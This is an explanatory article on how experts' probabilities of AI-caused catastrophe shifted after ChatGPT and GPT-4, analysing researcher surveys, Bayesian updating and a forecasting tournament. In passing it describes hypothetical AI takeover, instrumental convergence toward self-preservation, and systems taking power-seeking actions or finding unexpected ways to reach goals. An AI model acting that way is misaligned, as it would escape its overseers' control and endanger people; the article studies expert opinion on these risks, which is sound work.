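# How estimates of AI catastrophe changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4

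## What a probability of AI catastrophe measures, and what happened in 2022 and 2023

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. People in the field usually call this number P(doom), a shorthand that dates to about 2009 on the web forum LessWrong. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT and then a much stronger model, GPT-4, and some of the world's most-cited computer scientists had begun to warn that AI might cause human extinction.

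*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the largest repeated survey of AI researchers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, moved 13 years earlier. The median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, stayed at 5%. Researchers therefore came to expect the technology much sooner but, going by the median, did not think it more dangerous. How to interpret this result depends on what such a probability measures.

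A probability of AI catastrophe, often called P(doom), measures how strongly a person believes that one will happen. There is no standard method for computing it, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, because there are no past cases to count, so each person weighs the arguments and picks a figure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, who thinks it is effectively zero. Paul Christiano used to lead OpenAI's language-model alignment team, which worked on making models pursue what their developers or users intend. He has said that his own answer might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually with no new evidence behind the change. A ten-point shift between two interviews may therefore mean nothing.

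### Four choices inside one number

Christiano is also the clearest example of how much an estimate depends on the outcome in question. The figures he published in April 2023, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks down, include three that could each answer the question "what's your P(doom)?", and the largest is more than twice the smallest. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, made up of 11% from an AI takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, whether or not it kills most people. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years, which combines the 22% for takeovers, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for futures spoiled in some other way.

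People talk past each other when they use "p(doom)" for different outcomes. Isaac King (2024) argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* for dropping the term altogether. A commenter there described two people who hardly disagree, since both think human disempowerment is very likely. One says 90%, while the other says 5% because they took the question to be about everyone dying.

King's main complaint was about the deadline and the conditions. "AI kills us within 5 to 10 years" and "AI kills us within 80 to 200 years" are different claims with the same name. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay described how one person's estimates can differ widely depending on the deadline. Someone who thinks that today's language models will never amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most tasks), but that real AGI will be hard to align when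 it arrives, would give a low probability of catastrophe by 2030 and a high one by 2100.

Then there is the question of whether the estimate takes advanced AI for granted. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years in the 2020 book *The Precipice*. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, got Ord to take the figure apart. Ord saw about a 50% chance that somebody builds something more intelligent than humanity this century, and, if so, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future:

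0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord's 20% is a conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that advanced AI is built. His 10% is not conditional on advanced AI being built, so it isn't directly comparable with another person's 20% if that person was answering the conditional question.

The last choice is what to assume people will do about the danger. Ord's figures allow for a serious response. Ord put the total risk this century, from AI and everything else, at 1 in 6, and at about 1 in 3 if the world mostly ignored the problem. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, and at around 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it, but doubted that "no effort" is a coherent scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known pessimist, objects to P(doom) partly because it depends on what people do. In a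 thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reprints, Yudkowsky wrote that one wants "action-conditional doom", the probability given a particular course of action.

If an estimate includes the world's expected response, then the public alarm of 2023 was a reason to lower it. Ord told the interviewers that near misses and signs "impossible to ignore" would probably alert people to the danger.

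### How evidence should move an estimate

An update is a change in someone's probability in response to evidence or argument. Suppose a person starts at 5%. Picture 1,000 possible futures, 50 of which end in catastrophe and 950 of which don't. Now some piece of evidence turns up that is three times likelier if catastrophe is coming: say it appears in 60% of the bad futures and 20% of the others. That leaves 30 bad futures and 190 good ones that fit what the person has seen, and 30 out of 220 is about 14%. The general rule, due to Thomas Bayes, works on odds:

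new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Here the old odds are 1 to 19 and the ratio is 3, so the new odds are 3 to 19, which is the same 14%.

Nearly all the argument is about that ratio. GPT-4 startled many people, but that alone does not justify a higher estimate of danger. If a model that good was just as likely to appear in the safe futures as in the bad ones, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay where it was, however much the person's expectations about dates have changed. The new estimate also depends on the starting one. Evidence with a ratio of 3 takes one person from 1% to about 3% and another from 50% to 75%, even though both have read the evidence in the same way.

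### Where estimates stood before ChatGPT

In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Numerical estimates came much later. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked each person to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The question did not specify a time frame. Their definition of HLMI was also less demanding than the one in later surveys, since the machine only had to carry out most human professions at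 least as well as a typical human.

Of 549 people, 170 replied, and on average they gave existential catastrophe 18%. That average depends heavily on who was in the room:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
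| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |

The two more pessimistic groups had attended conferences that the surveyors organized, and they answered at much higher rates. Weighting the four groups equally lowers the mean from 18% to 14%. Some skeptics refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI's promises, who called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Both figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise, so comparing the 18% with the later surveys' median of 5% doesn't show that researchers had become less worried.

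Ord's 1 in 10 is the other common reference point, but Ord warned that each estimate in the book could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%. Many of the numbers people announced in 2023 fall inside that range. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, also noticed that Ord never says exactly which disasters the AI figure covers. It clearly includes an AI system that seizes control, but it is unclear whether it includes a tyrant who uses an obedient one. Ord's conditional 20% is close to the 18% from Müller and Bostrom's question, which was also conditional, but the questions are so different that the match could be luck.

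### The chronology

| Date | Event | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | | Müller and Bostrom's survey |
| 2016 | | First of the large surveys of machine-learning researchers |
| March 2020 | | Ord's 1 in 10 |
| Summer 2022 | | Second researcher survey |
| June–October 2022 | | Forecasting tournament on existential risks |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |
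| March 22, 2023 | Open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models | |
| April 2023 | | Christiano's figures |
| May 30, 2023 | Scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk | |
| Fall 2023 | | Third researcher survey |

Two large measurements finished just before ChatGPT came out, so they provide a decent baseline. The researcher survey was not run between summer 2022 and fall 2023, so it can't separate the effects of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both letters. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus are better suited to separating them because users can revise their numbers on any day.

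### What people mean when they say estimates rose

Someone who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% in 2021 and 15% in 2023 has changed their mind. Showing such a change requires an earlier estimate, and none exists for most of the well-known people who gave estimates in 2023.

That year, the public mostly saw people state a number for the first time. A scientist who told a reporter 20% in mid-2023 might have said 1% in 2021, or might have said 20% then too if a reporter had asked. The only evidence of whether the estimate changed is the scientist's own recollection, which deserves some weight, especially when it comes with reasons, but is weaker than a record from 2021.

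Surveys have a different weakness, since each round can reach different people. Grace and colleagues drew their samples from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023. An earlier study of timelines (people's probability distributions over when AI will reach some level of ability) shows how much this can matter. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed researchers who had answered the 2016 survey, and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers first contacted in 2019 gave a date of 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. Comparing only the first-time respondents from each survey would have suggested that opinion was stable, even though the researchers surveyed twice had pushed their date back by 14 years.

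### Three explanations and what each predicts

If some estimates really did rise, one explanation is that people learned something from the new models about how hard alignment is. Their estimates of conditional risk should then change even if their timelines haven't, and they should be able to name the model behavior that changed their minds. People who follow alignment research closely should react most, since they are best placed to interpret the evidence. The evidence could also lower estimates, because a chatbot that mostly does what its users ask might be good news.

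Alternatively, people may have come to expect advanced AI sooner. In that case, estimates with a deadline would rise even if conditional risk stayed the same. If Ord's 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century became 80%, his 1 in 10 risk estimate would become 16% with no change in his view of the danger itself, and even certainty that such AI would arrive would raise it only to 20%. Estimates with near deadlines should show the largest relative increases, and those with no deadline should barely change. The flat 5% in the researcher surveys is therefore weaker evidence against this explanation than it first appears, because the question asked in both years had no deadline. The version with a 100-year limit was new in 2023. A stronger form of the explanation holds that earlier arrival also raises conditional risk by leaving less time to prepare. People who hold this view can be expected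 to mention the lost time when they give their reasons.

The remaining possibility is that the case for worry was much the same as before, but more people heard it. If so, newcomers' estimates should have changed, while those of people who had studied the arguments for years should have stayed about the same. Field's survey of 111 AI experts gives this idea some support. It found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it by name only. This is a basic AI safety concept, the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. That may be because learning about these ideas makes people more concerned, but it could equally be because worried people read more about them.

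If attention drove the change, estimates should also have jumped after open letters and headlines but not after model releases. This is hard to test because the first open letter came out eight days after GPT-4.

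## Surveys of machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The flat 5% comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Her team asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It collected the 2022 answers between June 12 and August 3, before ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 answers in October, after it.

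### Who answered, and which questions they saw

The first two surveys went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the surveyors split the list of authors at random with another survey team and contacted about 4,271 people. They got 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

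In 2023 Grace and colleagues added four more publication venues and wrote to every author whose address they could find. They had 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 replies, or 15%. They first offered $50 to a small pilot group, found that many more people answered, and then offered it to everyone.

The wider pool probably didn't distort the comparison. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. Still, the 2022 and 2023 surveys reached different people. In 2022 the team also recontacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, to follow the same researchers over time, but the published comparison of answers before and after ChatGPT's release doesn't follow the same people.

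All respondents were asked a question much like Müller and Bostrom's, in which they assumed HLMI would exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2022 and 2023 surveys also included a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which had several versions. In one, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause this. In another, they estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it. A third, used only in 2023, added "within the next 100 years" to the first. Respondents were assigned versions at random and saw no more than one, so differences between the results reflect the wording or chance.

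| Question | Statistic | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| | Mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| | Share answering 10% or more | | 48% | 38% |
| | Answers | | 559 | 2,704 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | Median | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| | Mean (standard deviation) | | 15.7% (22.1) | 16.2% (23) |
| | Answers | | 149 | 1,321 |
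| The same, from inability to control AI | Median | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
| | Mean (standard deviation) | | 20.5% (26.2) | 19.4% (26) |
| | Answers | | 162 | 661 |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | Median | Not asked | Not asked | 5% |
| | Mean (standard deviation) | | | 14.4% (22.2) |
| | Answers | | | 655 |

The medians were stable, but a median is a poor measure of change when people answer in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general extinction question gave 10% or more. Had 51% done so, the median would have doubled to 10%. On the "extremely bad" question, the share answering 10% or more fell by ten percentage points, but the median didn't change.

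Individual answers varied widely around 5%. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and in 2023, one in ten put it at 25% or higher. Even among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction.

### How large a change could the survey have missed?

The means are more informative, and the published sample sizes and standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the answers are) allow a check on them. On the general extinction question the mean rose by 0.5 points. The standard error of that difference, meaning the typical size of the error that comes from sampling some researchers and not others, is:

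√(22.1² ÷ 149 + 23² ÷ 1,321) ≈ 1.9 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 4.3. A rise of 4.3 points would mean that researchers' average estimate had gone up by more than a quarter. Almost all of this uncertainty arises because only 149 people answered in 2022, so surveying more people in 2023 could not have removed it.

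On the loss-of-control question, the mean fell by 1.1 points, with a standard error of 2.3. Different people answered the two questions, so the results can be combined. Weighting each by its precision gives an average change of −0.2 points with a standard error of 1.5, or a range from about −3 to +3. This range rules out a doubling but not a modest rise or fall.

The mean answer to the "extremely bad" question fell from 14% to 9%, which is too big a drop to be sampling error. Grace and colleagues don't give standard deviations for this question in their text, but answers with those means would be most spread out if everyone had answered either 0% or 100%. Even then, the standard error of the drop would be only 1.6 points, about a third of the drop itself.

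Dropout is a more serious concern. Only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, against 95% in 2023, and just 559 of the 738 answered this question. If the missing 179 would all have answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, and most of the fall would disappear. This assumption is extreme, and nothing suggests that it is true. It would also affect the extinction questions, which come near the end of the survey. If the 27% who didn't finish would all have answered 0% on the general question, its 2022 mean would drop from 15.7% to about 11%, and the flat result would become a rise.

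It's also possible that 2022 was just an odd year. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in both 2016 and 2023, and the median was also the same in both years.

The answers don't fit together very well. In 2023, respondents gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9%, even though the question told them to assume that HLMI gets built. A random half of the same respondents gave an average of 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment, which most people would count as an extremely bad outcome. Dividing 100% among five boxes may have led people to put less in the last one, but the 2022 survey also used five boxes, and its two averages were much closer (14% and 15.7%).

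Respondents gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more probable. In 2022, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that this might be because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. It also mentioned the representativeness heuristic, a habit of finding a specific story more likely than a vague one because it sounds more typical. With about 150 people per question, chance was a reasonable guess. It was much less plausible by 2023, when the gap between the means was 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.2. Naming a cause therefore seems to raise people's answers, by about six times as much as the mean on the general question changed in the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

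### The dates moved, though by how much depends on the question

The surveyors asked when two milestones would become feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the technology. HLMI is defined in terms of tasks, while full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
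| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(The journal version of the 2023 results gives 2136 as the 2016 date for FAOL.)

The 13-year shift in forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is very unlikely to be noise. Grace and colleagues trimmed the extreme answers and found that, among respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, the expected wait shrank by about 12 years (95% interval roughly 8 to 17). The same calculation for full automation of labor (FAOL) gives a drop of 38 years (13 to 62). The expected wait until machines could do an AI researcher's job shrank by 22 years.

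More concrete predictions changed much less. Of 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or transcribing noisy speech, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, with an average shift of one year. This gives some reason to suspect that answers to the broader questions reflected a change in mood as well as in technical judgment. Alternatively, respondents may have expected AI to master the hardest tasks, which hold up HLMI, sooner than before, while the dates for easier tasks were already so near that they could not move much.

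Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task (HLMI) by 2047 but every job (FAOL) only by 2116, and the gap has exceeded sixty years in every round. This is hard to explain, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be the same or close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and people who got the FAOL question were first asked to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers.

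The format of the question also affects the answers, even when the definition is the same. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it exists within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first format produced an estimate of a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second a 50% chance within 34 years. This is a framing effect, a difference caused by how a question is asked. The 2047 date combines the answers to both formats.

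The surveyors combined individual answers into a single date by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves year by year. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the shape of the fitted curve hardly mattered, but that taking the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean mattered a great deal. A few people who are sure that HLMI is imminent raise the early part of the mean curve, and a few who think it may never come lower the late part. The median is less sensitive to both groups and gives a narrower range of dates.

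| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row is Adamczewski's preferred summary, which gives the two definitions equal weight. It puts the even-odds date 26 years later than the well-known one. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median improves on the mean, but more confidence in combining the two definitions. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey, and seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, and one gave both.

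The reanalysis also shows more clearly how much the researchers disagreed. The middle half of their estimates of the chance of full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

Adamczewski analyzed only the 2023 survey, so there is no comparable figure for how far the date moved after ChatGPT. It still seems to have moved earlier, because the dates under both definitions did. Even the question format that produced later dates in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022. The exact figure of 13 years is less reliable, because the same survey supports the 48-year shift under the other definition equally well.

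### Concern about safety rose before ChatGPT

The surveyors asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. The share answering "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022 (68% in the journal version) and 70% in 2023. The share answering "much more" had already risen from 14% to 33% by the summer of 2022. With samples of 167 and 263 people, the 20-point rise from 2016 to 2022 is about four standard errors, while the one-point rise from 2022 to 2023 is well within sampling error.

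The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome followed the same pattern. It halved from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022, then stayed at 10% in 2023. As far as one can tell from these questions, machine-learning researchers became more cautious about their field in the six years before ChatGPT, not in the year after.

The questions about alignment bear directly on whether researchers learned something from the new models about how hard alignment is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that a system optimizing for a goal that leaves out something people care about will often push that thing to an extreme, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The surveyors summarized this argument and asked whether it describes an important problem and how hard the problem is compared with others in AI.

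In both 2022 and 2023, 57% of respondents called the alignment problem harder or much harder than other problems, though the share answering "much harder" slipped from 26% to 21%. The share who thought the problem very important or among the most important in the field went from 58% to 54%, and "among the most important" alone fell from 21% to 13%. Grace and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 answers as the same pattern, which is fair, since most questions in 2022 went to a few hundred people at most and differences of a few points don't mean much. Respondents had rated the problem more important and harder in 2022 than in 2016, so this change also came before ChatGPT. The 2023 answers don't show that respondents came to see alignment as harder after GPT-4.

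Respondents also hadn't become more convinced by the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over research and speed up their own improvement. In 2022 and 2023, as in 2016, the median respondent gave about even odds that the argument is broadly right, a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession by then.

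In 2022, 59% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, after a year of open letters and interviews expressing worry about AI, 55% said so.

Several questions were new in 2023, so their answers cannot be compared with earlier surveys. Respondents considered 11 possible traits of leading AI systems in 2043, and 82% thought that at least some systems would be likely to find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. Most respondents also doubted that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Of the scenarios they rated for the next thirty years, the most respondents (86%) thought false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme"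 concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%). Respondents were divided on the pace of progress, with 35% saying that slower progress would make them more optimistic about the future and 38% saying that faster progress would.

### Do the 5% answers mean what they seem to?

Critics of the survey have mostly attacked the level of the risk estimates, not the trend, and Grace answers them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One complaint is that 85% of the people invited in 2023 didn't reply, and that those who did may be unusually worried about AI.

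Grace's team tried to limit and measure response bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages before having to answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. The team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. These differences are sizable, but they matter less than they might because the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia, and seniority made little difference to the "extremely bad" answers.

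Among respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median on the extinction questions was also 5%, compared with 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. This is the best evidence that the results don't just reflect worried researchers choosing to respond, since people who have barely considered the topic are unlikely to fill in a survey out of fear of it. A $50 payment could easily explain why they took part.

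An event at Harvard gives some idea of what heavy self-selection can look like. Before it began, the organizers put an adapted version of the general extinction question to people who had chosen to attend, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%. The wording differed a little, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the AI Impacts survey, but that survey clearly didn't reach an audience like this one. Selection could also bias results the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

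A constant bias would not distort the measured change between surveys, but a bias that differed between 2022 and 2023 would. Besides the dropouts, one possible source of such a bias is publicity. The *New York Times* and *The Economist* both cited the 2022 results in 2023, so some of that year's invitees must have known what kind of survey this was. That could have attracted worried researchers or put off annoyed ones. Grace thinks recognition had little effect, partly because the survey had produced the same 5% median for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2016, when hardly anybody had heard of AI Impacts.

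Grace largely concedes the next complaint, that nobody knows what outcomes the respondents had in mind. The team added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if people survive, so the 5% can't be divided between extinction and disempowerment. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total. A newspaper that reports a "5% chance of human extinction" is therefore claiming more than the survey found.

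The most radical objection is that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller. Most people have no feel for tiny probabilities, and 5% can simply mean "unlikely". Ezra Karger and colleagues tested this in 2023 on college graduates in the general public. Some gave their estimate of existential risk from AI in the ordinary way. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were lower by a factor of almost a million. That reduction would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

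Grace has several replies. A person who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of them also meant a tiny number. People who have thought hard about AI risk have presumably encountered other small probabilities, yet they give somewhat higher answers than everyone else. As far as Grace knows, only one experiment has found the effect.

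The reply about whole numbers is the weakest of these, because respondents may not be rounding. A person without a sense of scale has no figure such as 0.0001% in mind to round; they think of a number only once the wording of the question suggests a range. The reply about the rest of the distribution is better, though it supports the mean more than the median. Researchers with mathematical training may well be harder to sway than the general public, but testing this would require showing AI researchers the lightning example. Until someone does, the 5% is better read as "a small chance that isn't negligible" than as a measurement. The comparison over time is more reliable, since respondents in both years answered the same questions without any examples to set the scale.

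### Other surveys, and the missing 2024 results

In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also asked how good or bad advanced AI would be in the long run. They contacted 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 took part. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, against 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues had reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of the technology, and AI Impacts doesn't consider much of their data directly comparable. Framing had large effects on answers to the timeline questions, so wording alone could easily explain the three-point gap, without any temporary drop in concern.

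Two other surveys from these years covered the same broad subject. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17% were pessimistic. The first survey came before ChatGPT and the second after it, but their questions differ too much for the results to show a trend.

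Grace's team ran its survey again in 2024, but the results, which would show whether opinion moved once researchers had spent more time with the new models, don't appear to have been published. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in a web forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace answered on July 30, 2025 that the results should be out soon. The AI Impacts FAQ, which Grace wrote after a journal had published the 2023 results that October, still described them as "coming soon". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still cited the 2023 round for researchers' views on HLMI. Only a few details about who took part in the 2024 survey have emerged. Four respondents mentioned Grace by name in their written answers, and of the dozen people who explained why they had declined, two said one reason was to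 prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

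## A forecasting tournament held just before ChatGPT, and its follow-ups

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, began its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 people forecast dangers to humanity, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The researchers who answered the earlier surveys, by contrast, had worked alone and did not have to defend their estimates. About half of the tournament's participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The rest were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

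### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally pay whoever turns out to be right, but feedback on questions about 2100 comes too slowly for that to work, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out. The institute therefore mixed its long-range questions with dozens of shorter ones. It also paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants went through four stages of deliberation, which *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes as a way to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

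The participants who were best at guessing other people's answers gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. The institute treats it as an open question whether this skill has anything to do with judging extinction risk. People who are good at guessing others' answers may also be good at judging risk, or people with typical views may just find it easier to guess what everyone else thinks.

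| Median forecast, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Any cause kills at least 10% of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Any cause leads to human extinction | 6% | 1% |

(The experts in the first two rows are the AI experts.)

The AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. No other subject divided the two groups as much in percentage points, but AI stands out less in relative terms. A commenter on the announcement quoted median estimates for extinction by nuclear war of 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among superforecasters, a ratio of more than seven. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Part of the gap on AI therefore seems to reflect a general sense of how fragile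 the world is, rather than a view about AI.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure therefore comes only from experts who were willing to spend four months debating the end of the world.

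The debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants. The published results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), show that neither side materially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question by the time it came. Another had never known a comment thread to produce the kind of conversation that changes people's views. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants hadn't met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, wasn't long enough to absorb them.

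### A second attempt, weeks after GPT-4

The institute tested these explanations by repeating the debate with fewer people and much more support. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The project ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, starting 18 days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and involved 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI.

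The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the tournament, where each had estimated the chance of extinction from AI at below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Skeptics and concerned participants met in one-on-one video calls every two weeks. The institute asked the skeptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history. Most of the skeptics also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. In a final survey, each side summarized the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

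Here, "existential catastrophe" meant only extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live under permanent AI control would not count.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned: median | 25% | 20% |
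| Concerned: mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned: range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics: median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics: mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics: range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so the group showed no clear shift. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. Three of the six explained that governments and the public had begun to respond to the risk. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public opinion "culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures", presumably the extinction statement of May 30. Another went from 21% to 18% after concluding that the United States and the European Union would probably adopt some useful regulation.

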